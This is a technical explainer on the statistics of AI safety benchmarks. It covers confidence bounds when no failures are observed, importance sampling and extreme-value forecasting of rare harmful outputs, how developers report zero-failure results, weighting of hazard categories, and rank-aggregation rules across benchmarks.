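Independence matters more. In the earlier example of 100 requests with five wordings each and a correlation of 0.3 between wordings, clustering multiplied the variance by 2.2. Kaur's simplest correction divides the 500 prompts by 2.2, which leaves 227 effective prompts and an upper bound of 1.3%. Kaur describes this as a rough approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives about 1.0%. If the wordings of a request always succeed or fail together, the benchmark has only 100 independent trials and the bound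 is 3.0%.

When a run has no failures, every score is the same, so the correlation can't be computed and the run can't show which of these figures is right. Kaur's reporting template accepts either an estimate of the correlation from the run or an upper limit on it. Only the upper limit is available in this case, and the safest choice is to count each family of wordings as one trial.

When a red team adapts each prompt to the model's earlier replies, the whole campaign counts as one independent trial, however many prompts it contains. One campaign can still provide a lot of evidence. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts at a rate of 0.1%. To estimate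 the 90%, the evaluator has to run the same campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says laboratories almost never report this figure.

Finally, a result of zero observed failures applies only to the population that the prompts represent. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks to 9,089 ordinary chat requests and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the requests. The comparison did not include real attacks, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of them.

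### More prompts or more dangerous ones

Adding prompts is the most dependable way to lower the bound, because it needs no assumption about where the failures are. But keeping the chance of false certification below 5% at a failure rate of 0.01% takes almost 360,000 responses for twelve models, and all the prompts have to be different.

An evaluator can instead choose prompts that are likely to cause failures and then correct for having chosen them. This is *importance sampling*. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the problem for language models and used this identity:

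$$\Pr_{x \sim P}(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}(\text{failure on } x)\right]$$

$P$ is the population the evaluator cares about, and $Q$ is the distribution the prompts come from. Each failure counts in proportion to its prompt's probability under $P$ divided by its probability under $Q$.

Suppose that 1% of harmful requests are of a risky type on which a model fails 5% of the time, and that it never fails on the others. The overall failure rate is 0.05%, and a random sample of 500 prompts would contain no failures 78% of the time. If the evaluator instead draws half of the 500 from the risky type, the model fails on about 12 or 13. To correct for the oversampling, each failure is given a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The estimate then averages 0.05%, with a standard error of 0.014 percentage points. Random sampling would need about 25,600 prompts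 for the same precision.

The method is unbiased, but a single estimate can still be far from the true rate. Suppose the model also fails on one in 1,000 of the other requests, which raises its true rate to about 0.15%. The 250 ordinary prompts will produce none of these failures 78% of the time, and the estimate will then be about 0.05%, a third of the true rate. When one does appear, it counts as almost two failures and adds 0.4 percentage points to the estimate. Evaluators should therefore distrust an estimate that depends on one or two heavily weighted failures, and even a stable estimate may have missed some failures.

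The evaluator also has to know $P(x)$. Wu and Hilton could compute it because they built their inputs from randomly drawn tokens. Nobody knows the probability of a particular human request, so the weights on a real benchmark would have to come from the shares of broad types of request, as in the example.

Reweighting responses is easier, because the model supplies the probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt fixed and made the model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sampled from this unsafe version and weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The unsafe version must be able to produce every response the original can, and mixing in some of the original model's word probabilities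 guarantees this.

They tested the method on five models and the 313 StrongREJECT requests, using 10,000 ordinary responses per request as the reference. The weighted estimates matched the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would find no failures 95% of the time. But the reference is weak for probabilities that low, because 10,000 responses would contain only one failure on average.

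Their reference data also show that one response per request may not be enough to rank models. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 responses per request, Llama had given at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. Some of the increase could be false alarms, because a judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests at least once even if the model always refused.

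Only the developer could use this method on a closed model, because it requires access to the model's activations. It also doesn't reduce prompt noise.

### Extrapolating from prompts that nearly fail

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a few hundred prompts to try to predict failures among tens of thousands. They replaced the 0/1 label with the *elicitation probability*, the probability that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour. This can be above zero even if no harmful response appears. In most of their experiments, they used a surrogate, a probability-based score for a fixed harmful text or keyword.

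Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-s}$$

Jones and colleagues estimated the constants $C$ and $s$ from the ten riskiest prompts in the sample and extended the curve to larger $n$. In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in $n$, one prompt in 10,000 will have a probability above $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will have one above $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts from the same distribution would almost certainly show no failures.

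They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with two Claude models and their base versions. From 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones:

| Result | Extrapolation from the ten riskiest prompts | Log-normal curve fitted to all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
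| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The extrapolation was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Larger samples improved accuracy, and 86% of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

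Ten points are few for fitting a curve, and Jones and colleagues warn that the forecast is sensitive to which prompts are sampled. They also assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution.

### When a biased estimate beats a count of zero

Mean squared error is a poor way to judge estimates of rare failure rates because it can favor reporting zero without running a test. At a true rate of 0.001%, a count from 500 prompts has a root mean squared error of 0.014 percentage points, and an extrapolation that is always ten times too high has an error of 0.009 points. Reporting zero for every model has an error of only 0.001 points.

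Wu and Hilton therefore scored estimates by their ratio to the truth. With a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, their loss is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, one ten times too low costs 6.7, and an estimate of zero costs infinitely much.

Wu and Hilton tested several methods of estimating the probability of a rare event, a particular token becoming the model's top choice, on transformers with one to four layers. They measured the true probabilities, between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, on 4.3 billion random inputs, and gave each method only 65,536 model calls. Importance sampling did best, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton first adjusted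 every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have in practice.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test without that adjustment, using a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. Importance sampling often found no failing input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. QLD never returned zero, but it overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Their own method works through a series of increasingly demanding thresholds and multiplies the estimated probabilities of passing each one. It had less bias than QLD and did best or tied when the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD did best because it tends to overestimate.

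A developer deciding on a release can therefore reasonably prefer the overestimate. A ranking depends more on whether the errors vary between models. In Parulekar and Liu's data, QLD's errors varied less from token to token than those of the less biased method. The test covered only single tokens in very small models, so it is unknown whether QLD's errors would also vary less between models. The test's reference value is also noisy, since at a probability of $10^{-9}$ it rests on about four occurrences, a relative standard error of 48%.

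Extrapolation loses its advantage once failures start to appear. With ten expected failures, a plain count has a relative standard error of about 32%, far better than the factor of 50 in the forecasts above.

A single failure can show that an extrapolation is too low. If the predicted rate is one in a million, the probability of seeing a failure in 500 prompts is only 0.05%, so a failure there means the forecast is almost certainly wrong. Detecting an overestimate takes more data, since rejecting a forecast of 0.01% requires about 30,000 prompts without a failure. An evaluator can test the method earlier by fitting it to 500 prompts and predicting how risky the riskiest of 5,000 others will be. That check still wouldn't find a separate cause of failure, such as a phrase in one request in 100,000 that always makes the model comply. The ten riskiest prompts in a sample of 500 give no information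 about such a phrase, and a deliberate search is more likely to find it.

### How developers report zeros

An October 2026 audit by Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, looked at how eight developers state zero or near-zero results. It took one claim from each, and three came with counts. The bounds in the last column follow from those counts if the trials are independent:

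| Developer and model | Result | What the denominator counts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 | Attempts at one task | 26% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | Reverse-engineering challenges, 30 attempts each | 53% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | Hacking challenges, 5 to 30 attempts each | 21% |

These tests of dangerous capabilities didn't use random samples of tasks from a population, so the bounds mainly show how little one could conclude from such small numbers. The selected claims from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft had no denominator. Microsoft, for example, reported a 0% rate of self-harm defects for Phi-4-Mini without a count or a rounding rule. If it rounded to whole percentages, 0% could mean two failures in 500. For Mistral, Singh found no qualifying document among 50 news posts.

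The audit doesn't show how common these practices are, and Singh doesn't claim that it does. Singh favoured the earliest qualifying document from each developer, and all seven date from January to August 2025. A developer that omits the denominator from one claim may also report it elsewhere. Kaur's preliminary review of nine developer documents had a similar result. Only one harm rate came with an exact numerator and denominator, and none came with information about how closely the trials were related.

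An exact count of failed prompts can still leave the failure rate per response unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The model gave five responses to each prompt, so between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were more harmful than a standard refusal, a rate between 0.24% and 1.2%.

A usable report of zero failures on the 500-prompt benchmark would include the number of prompts, distinct requests behind them, and responses per prompt. It would also include who checked the flagged responses and what share of harmful responses the judge catches.

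## Combining category scores by average, weight or worst case

The company choosing among twelve models has ten category rates for each. Its specification gives the ten rates equal weight in each model's overall score. The company could instead give more weight to hazards that its users ask about often or that do more damage, judge each model by its worst category, or publish the rates without an overall score.

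### Equal weights

When every category has the same number of prompts, the equally weighted average equals the share of all responses that are harmful. It suits an evaluator who has no good reason to rank one hazard above another. It also has less sampling noise than any other weighting if the category rates are equally noisy.

Even in an equally weighted average, the way a benchmark divides hazards into categories determines how much each hazard counts. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve hazard categories, one of which covers election, financial, health and legal advice. If the benchmark listed these four separately, advice would make up 27% of the average instead of 8%.

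Unequal numbers of prompts have the same effect if the evaluator pools all responses. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an earlier version of that benchmark, which had 43,090 prompts in seven categories. Templates that inserted the names of many groups produced 27,250 prompts about hate, so pooling would have given hate 63% of the weight. To weight hazards equally on such a benchmark, an evaluator has to compute each category's rate and then average the rates.

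### Weights by prevalence

If the company wants to know how many harmful responses its users will receive, it should weight each category by how often users make such requests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a formula for this, based on their review of 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 79% of the benchmarks use a pass or fail rate as their main or only metric. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. (They coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative.) Their formula is

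$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of the four results in their main table don't follow from the inputs beside them. The last three columns below give frequencies per 100,000 queries:

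| Category | Prevalence | Refusal rate, main table | Printed result | Formula with the printed inputs | Formula with the appendix's refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 95.1% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 80.6% | 1,150 | 153 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 84.8% | 120 | 901 | 1,150 |

The appendix lists a refusal rate of 84.8% for violence and 80.6% for sexual content, so the main table appears to have swapped the two categories' refusal rates and results. With the correct rates, sexual content is the most frequent of the four problems, nearly ten times as frequent as violence.

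Yu and colleagues' claim that their method preserves the ranking of models holds within a category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same prevalence, but not always for a total. With equal weights on the four categories, Claude 3 Opus failed to refuse 14.9% of requests and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed to refuse 17.1%. Adding up the calibrated frequencies reverses the order, with about 2,000 per 100,000 queries for Opus and 1,370 for Llama. This happens because sexual content has 86% of the weight in the total, and Opus refused fewer of those requests than Llama did.

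The order would change back only if sexual requests made up less than about 0.4% of queries, a plausible share for a workplace assistant. The company therefore needs data on how common each category is in its own service or a similar one. The formula also treats every response that isn't a refusal as harmful, and real requests as being as likely to succeed as the benchmark's prompts in the same category.

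### The noise from unequal weights

If category $j$ has weight $w_j$, $n_j$ prompts and a score variance of $v_j$, the standard error of the weighted average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{w_j^2\,v_j}{n_j}}$$

Suppose one category in the running example has a weight of 0.55 and the other nine have 0.05 each. If the true rate is 5% in every category, the standard error of the total rises from 0.97 to 1.76 points, as if the benchmark had 154 prompts. An evaluator who knows the weights in advance can avoid this increase by dividing the prompts in the same proportions, with 275 in the heavy category and 25 in each of the others. The standard error of the total returns to 0.97 points, but each of the nine small categories has a standard error of 4.4 points.

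With 50 prompts in every category, equal weights can estimate an unequally weighted target more accurately than the correct weights do. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points between categories, the root mean squared error is 1.72 points for the plain average and 1.76 for the correctly weighted average. With 500 prompts per category, these errors are 1.46 and 0.56. Equal weights have the smaller error only when the sampling variance of a category's rate exceeds the variance between the true rates. At 50 prompts, applying the correct weights to partially pooled rates does better than either, with an error of about 1.4 points.

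### Weights by severity

Counting harmful answers by frequency alone gives one about a weapon the same weight as one about a parking fine. An evaluator who wants to estimate total harm has to multiply each category's frequency by a severity weight, which means deciding how many minor harms equal one serious harm. For a benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues asked experts to put four levels of clinical need on a common scale, which gave weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

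The harm calculation multiplies these weights by estimates of how many teenagers use each model and how far its responses fall short. For scenarios about suicide attempts, the estimated harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. Both models gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time, but the calculation gave OpenAI's platform a 59% share of use and Anthropic's 3%. Dividing each estimate by platform share gives GPT-5.6 Sol the lower figure. A public-health agency could use the total to decide where to act first, but the total doesn't show which model is safer for an individual teenager.

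Severity is also hard to summarise when a few cases cause most of the harm. Yu and colleagues estimate that copyright failures would cost a medium-sized platform about $10,000 a year. They use a loss of $31,591 per case, the geometric mean of past court awards. An expected cost requires the ordinary average, which a few very large awards raise. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average and the annual cost are both about 13 times as high.

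### The worst category and its bias

Someone who wants help with a cyberattack doesn't care how reliably a model refuses to write hate speech. For a claim about such users, good results in nine categories can't make up for a bad one, and the worst category is the natural score. The rule also requires no weights. A category's weight can't exceed 1, so

$$\max_{w}\sum_j w_j\theta_j = \max_j \theta_j$$

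where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. A model whose worst category has a true rate of 6% will have an overall rate of at most 6% under any mix of these requests.

A worst-case score uses the highest observed failure rate, which on average overestimates the highest true rate because taking the maximum tends to select a category whose rate is high by chance. If all ten categories have a true rate of 5%, the highest observed rate averages about 10% with 50 prompts per category and about 6.5% with 500. For ten categories with the same size and true rate, the excess is about 1.54 standard errors of one category's rate, plus a little more at low rates because the distribution is skewed. When categories differ in size, those with the fewest prompts are the most likely to have a high rate by chance.

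The bias doesn't cancel when the evaluator compares two models. Suppose model A has a true rate of 5% in all ten categories, while model B has 4% in nine categories and 15% in the tenth. With 50 prompts per category, A's highest observed rate averages 10.1% and B's averages 15.3%. B's figure is hardly biased because the tenth category usually comes out worst. The observed gap between the models' worst categories therefore averages about 5 points, although the true gap is 10.

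### Correcting the highest rate

One correction is to shrink each category rate toward the model's average before picking the highest. With the weight of 0.49 from the earlier example, A's highest rate falls from 10.1% to about 7.5%, but B's falls from 15.3% to about 10%, well below its true value. When categories have equal numbers of prompts, the highest shrunk rate is 49% of the highest observed rate plus 51% of the average, so ranking models by it is a compromise between the worst-case rule and the average.

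Another correction uses bounds that hold for all categories at once. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted 5% risk of error equally among the ten categories, which gives each a 99.5% bound. A category's lower bound then exceeds 5% only if at least eight of its 50 responses are harmful. Model A reaches eight in at least one category in only 3% of runs, but B's bad category reaches eight in only 48% of runs.

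An evaluator who wants to show that every category is below a limit doesn't need this correction. The 95% upper bound for the category with the highest true failure rate falls below that rate at most 5% of the time, and the highest of the ten upper bounds is at least as high as that bound. However, the evaluator may need a large sample, because even a perfect score on 50 prompts can't establish a failure rate below 5%.

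The most direct correction is to test the flagged category on a second sample of prompts and report only the new rate, which is an unbiased estimate for that category. With 200 new prompts, model A's new rate averages 5%. Model B's averages just under 14%, because the first sample flags the wrong category in about one run in eight. Combining the old and new results would bring back some of the bias and raise A's average to 6.0%.

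The threshold for drawing a second sample can be low, because a false alarm only means running extra prompts. If the company retests whenever a model's worst category has at least six harmful responses out of 50, it retests A in 32% of runs and B in 81%.

### Which rule finds the more harmful model

Model B is worse than model A by either rule, since its average is 5.1% and its worst category is at 15%. A second version of B has a rate of 7% in every category. This table shows how often each rule rates B as more harmful than A, with 50 prompts per category and ties counted as half. It assumes that the two models' results are independent, and the last row uses 200 extra prompts for each model:

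| Rule | B at 4% in nine categories and 15% in one | B at 7% everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 53% | 91% |
| Highest observed rate | 83% | 78% |
| Highest shrunk rate | 81% | 86% |
| New rate in the flagged category | 92% | 80% |

When B's failures are concentrated in one category, the worst-case rule gives B the higher score in 78% of runs, ties in 11% and gives A the higher score in 11%. When B is worse in every category, the rule is right in 70% of runs, ties in 17% and is wrong in 13%. It does worse than averaging in this second case because it uses one category's data from each model and ignores the other 450 responses. The highest shrunk rate uses all the responses, so it does reasonably well in both cases and is a good choice when the evaluator doesn't know which pattern to expect.

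More data makes the worst-case rule more accurate in both cases. With 500 prompts per category, it orders the models correctly at least 99% of the time, while the average is still right only 59% of the time when the failures are concentrated. If B's bad category were at 13% instead of 15%, B's true average would be 4.9%, and extra prompts would make the average more likely to rank B as safer. That ranking would be right for a company counting harmful responses under an equal mix of requests, but not for one worried about attackers who target the weak category.

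Weights would help in the concentrated case only if the largest one fell on B's 15% category. With a weight of 0.55 there, B scores as more harmful on the weighted average in about 94% of runs. If that weight falls on one of B's 4% categories instead, B's true weighted score is 4.55%, below A's 5%.

### How AILuminate combines hazard grades

MLCommons has tried both an average and a worst-case rule. Version 0.5 of its benchmark used the lowest of seven hazard grades as the overall grade, to reduce the risk of overstating a system's safety. Five of the 13 systems tested got the worst grade, "high risk".

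Version 1.0 pools all 12,000 responses, 1,000 for each of its twelve hazard categories, so the categories count equally. It compares the share of violating responses with that of a reference system, made up of the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. The reference rate is the higher of the two models' rates.

| Grade | Share of violating responses |
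|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

Pooling makes the overall grade much steadier. Suppose a system's true rate equals the reference rate, exactly 1%, on each of twelve hazards. With 1,000 prompts per hazard, a worst-case rule would give an overall grade of Fair or worse in about 64% of runs, because at least one hazard would be graded that low. The pooled rate would almost always earn a Good.

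An overall grade of Good can hide a serious weakness in one hazard. If a system matches the reference on eleven hazards, its rate on the twelfth can be almost seven times the reference rate before the overall grade falls to Fair. Readers can find this weakness in the individual hazard grades, which MLCommons publishes alongside the overall grade.

The largest source of error Ghosh and colleagues have observed is the judge's mistakes. They designed the judge to miss few violations, so it wrongly flags many safe responses. They use the judge's two error rates to calculate a range for each score, and this range can span several grades. They argue that the mistakes affect the grades much less than the range suggests, because the reference score has the same bias.

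That argument is only partly right, because a constant number of false alarms cancels in the difference between two rates but not in their ratio. Take the judge from the running example, with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and a reference with a true rate of 1%. A system with a true rate of 3% has three times the reference rate and should get a Poor. With this judge, the measured rates are 4.6% for the system and 2.9% for the reference, a ratio of 1.6, so the system gets a Fair. A system with a true rate of 0.4% should get a Very Good but gets a Good, with a measured ratio of 0.8. False alarms move every system's ratio closer to 1, so systems worse than the reference look safer than they are and better ones look less safe. No system can get an Excellent with this judge, because even a perfectly safe one would have a measured rate of 2%.

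If a judge's mistakes are common in one hazard, they can distort a worst-case score more than an average. When people checked 660 responses that the version 0.5 judge had flagged, they found 302 of them safe. A cluster of these false alarms in one hazard could have lowered a system's overall grade even if the system had no real weakness.

### The case for publishing no total

Combining category scores into any total requires deciding how much of one harm equals another, and readers may reasonably disagree with that decision. A school and a bank, for example, would choose different weights. If the evaluator publishes the rate for each category, both can apply their own weights.

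A total can also combine results that don't belong on one scale. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, separately judges whether a response completed the task, followed the policy, posed a visible risk or was a refusal. A response can follow the policy but refuse a harmless request, and a single pass or fail wouldn't show which of these the evaluator was scoring. Reynolds says the evidence doesn't justify a universal safety score. The 18 test items are too few to support any general score, so the distinction between the judgements is the stronger part of the argument. That distinction applies less directly to ten hazard categories that all use the same definition of a harmful response.

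The argument for an overall grade is that people have to make a single decision. MLCommons designed its overall grade for non-specialists with yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy or release a system. Without it, they would have to combine twelve category grades themselves, probably with weights they never state.

If one model is safer in every category, separate scores can show that it is safer overall without any weights, but sampling noise usually hides this. If model A's true failure rate is 5% in every category and model B's is 7%, A's observed rate is no higher than B's in all ten categories in only about 5% of runs with 50 prompts per category. A reader would nearly always see a mixed result and might conclude that the models have different strengths, but the average orders them correctly 91% of the time.

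An evaluator can publish the separate scores along with a total and show how much the total depends on the weights. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a platform that shows results by category in a format like a nutrition label. Its developers also recalculated the overall scores with all component benchmarks weighted equally, and again with each one left out in turn. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends plotting how a total changes with the task weights, taking standard errors into account. On a set of image-recognition tasks, its methods showed that one model did best on certain types of task despite a poor overall score.

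The company could check whether its choice among the twelve models depends on the weights by averaging the categories equally, then doubling each category's weight in turn. If the same model stays first by more than the noise in the paired difference, the company doesn't need to settle the exact weights. If the leader changes, the company has to decide which hazards matter more before it chooses a model.

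## Ranking models across several benchmarks

The company's ten hazard categories share one judge and one definition of a harmful response, but separate benchmarks usually don't. One may report the percentage of harmful replies while another grades their severity from 1 to 10. To get a single ranking from such results, an evaluator has to put the scores on a common scale or keep only the order of the models on each benchmark.

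### Four rules and four winners

Suppose, as illustration, that four models take seven benchmarks of 500 prompts each. These are their harmful-response rates in percent, so lower is safer:

| Benchmark | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 12 |

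The *mean of rescaled scores* puts every benchmark on the same scale, here 0 to 100, and averages.

*Mean win rate* counts how often a model beats another. With $n$ benchmarks, $m$ models and $x_{ib}$ as the rate of model $i$ on benchmark $b$, it is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{n(m-1)}\sum_{b}\sum_{j \ne i}\mathbf{1}(x_{ib} < x_{jb})$$

A tie counts as a win for neither model.

On each benchmark, the *Borda count* gives $m-1$ points to the best of $m$ models, $m-2$ to the next, and so on down to 0. Tied models share their points equally. Without ties or missing scores, Borda and mean win rate produce the same order.

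A *Kemeny ranking* is the order that contradicts the fewest individual results, where a result is one model beating another on one benchmark. A computer can search the about 479 million possible orders of twelve models, but the number grows so fast with each added model that evaluators often approximate this ranking with a Borda count, as Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Vote'n'Rank*.

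| Rule | P | Q | R | S | Order, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 7.3 | P, Q, R, S |
| Mean win rate | 29% | 52% | 48% | 48% | Q, then R and S together, P |
| Borda count | 6.5 | 11 | 12.5 | 12 | R, S, Q, P |
| Kemeny | | | | | S, R, Q, P |

Each rule picks a different winner, and the Kemeny order is the reverse of the order by mean. S comes first under Kemeny because it wins more benchmarks than it loses against each rival. It beats R on two benchmarks, loses on one and ties on four, and it beats both P and Q on four and loses on three. But its wins are narrow, and it loses to P by as much as 20 points. R leads the Borda count because it shares the points in five ties. Mean win rate gives no credit for those ties, so Q ranks first under that rule.

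### What moves each ranking

On benchmark 6, R and S each gave 70 harmful responses to 500 prompts. If S had given 65, its rate would be 13% instead of 14%, a change smaller than the standard error of about 1.6 points. S would then beat R on that benchmark, take the lead in the Borda count and tie with Q on mean win rate. Its mean rate of harmful responses would fall only from 7.3% to 7.1%, and it would still rank last on that measure.

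Such changes are hard to avoid when models are close. Two models with the same true rate of 14% and independent results would tie exactly in only about 4% of runs, and in the rest one would get a full win by luck.

The mean, by contrast, is sensitive to large differences. Q is safer than P on six of the seven benchmarks, but P has the better mean because Q's harmful-response rate on benchmark 1 is 12%. If that rate were 5%, Q would have the best mean, and the order under every other rule would stay the same. Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A 12% harmful-response rate does more damage than a 5% one, and a rule that uses only ranks doesn't account for the difference.

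The choice of scale matters just as much. A common method rescales the scores on each benchmark so that the best model gets 0 and the worst gets 1. In the example, this moves P from first to last and puts R in the lead, because the 2-point spread on benchmark 4 now counts as much as the 20-point spread on benchmark 1. The results also depend on which models are compared, since the best and worst scores among them set the ends of the scale.

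A model's mean win rate depends by definition on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose the developer of S also submits a smaller version that is half a point worse on every benchmark. S beats the smaller version on all seven benchmarks, while R beats it on five and Q on three. S rises from joint second to first, with a win rate of 61%, even though the scores of P, Q, R and S have not changed.

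*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) examined HELM, Stanford University's public collection of language-model tests. It found that the top two of 37 models, davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the weaker Cohere Medium was in the comparison. This may happen regularly, because developers often release several sizes of one model with similar strengths. HELM's formula also skipped missing scores. If a model had win rates of 90%, 90% and 0% on three benchmarks, its developer could therefore raise its average from 60% to 90% by not reporting the last one.

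Stanford has since replaced mean win rate with mean score. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025), a new leaderboard of 22 models and five tests, made the change because mean win rate depends on which models are being compared, and because small variations in a test's scores can invert ranks. Four of the five tests already had scores between 0 and 1. The fifth used a scale of 1 to 10, which they mapped onto 0 to 1 using the ends of the scale instead of the best and worst models' scores, so adding a model can't change another model's score.

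When the models were ranked by mean score, Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, mainly because it scored high on one mathematics test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 0.674. With 448 to 1,000 questions per test, each mean has a standard error of roughly 0.007, so a lead of 0.005 doesn't establish which model is better.

Adding questions would reduce that error but wouldn't show which tests belong in the collection. Perlitz and colleagues repeatedly redrew HELM's 16 core tests at random, as if its designers had chosen equally good alternatives, and the top two models swapped places in 22% of the draws. Counting the 40 datasets inside those tests separately reduced this to 14%. Redrawing the questions affected the full ranking much less than redrawing the tests, although neighbouring models still often swapped places.

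### Why no rank-based rule is perfect

Suppose three benchmarks rank three models in the orders P–Q–R, Q–R–P and R–P–Q. Two of the three put P above Q, two put Q above R, and two put R above P. If the evaluator decides each pair by majority, the result is a cycle in which no model comes first.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem with benchmarks as voters and models as candidates. For three or more models and three or more benchmarks, no rule that uses only ranks can produce a consistent overall ranking and meet all these conditions:

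- No single benchmark decides every comparison regardless of the others.
- If every benchmark ranks P above Q, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of P and Q depends only on how the benchmarks order those two, so adding another model can't reverse it.
- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.

Mean win rate and Borda break the third condition, as the smaller version of S showed. Majority voting on each pair satisfies it but can produce cycles. If there is no cycle, a Kemeny ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and adding a model can't change the order of the others unless it creates a cycle. If there is a cycle, the Kemeny ranking has to disagree with at least one majority, and adding a model can change which one.

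The theorem does not apply to a mean of scores on fixed scales, because the mean uses the size of each gap between scores. But someone has to choose the scales, and Zhang and Hardt point out that a benchmark with widely spread scores can then dominate the total. Benchmark 1 does this in the invented table, where removing it gives Q a better mean than P.

They also tested how unstable real rankings are. They measured a benchmark collection's *diversity* by how much its tests disagree about the order of the models, and its *sensitivity* by how much the overall ranking can shift under changes that shouldn't matter. For rankings by win rate, the change is adding a model. For rankings by mean, it can be random errors in a test's answer key, which bring all the scores closer together without changing their expected order. Across 18 collections, the more diverse ones were also more sensitive. None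 had a better trade-off between diversity and sensitivity than a straight line between two extremes, one where all tests give the same ranking and one where rankings are random.

This pattern appears in existing benchmarks but has not been proved to hold in general. The sensitivity figures also describe the largest change a search could find, so adding a typical model would have a smaller effect. Rofin and colleagues tested ordinary additions and found that the effect depended heavily on the rule. They started with two random systems from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark with 30 systems, and added the others one at a time. On average, the order of the first two changed about eight times under Borda, three times under a rule that counts majority wins over opponents, and never under the mean.

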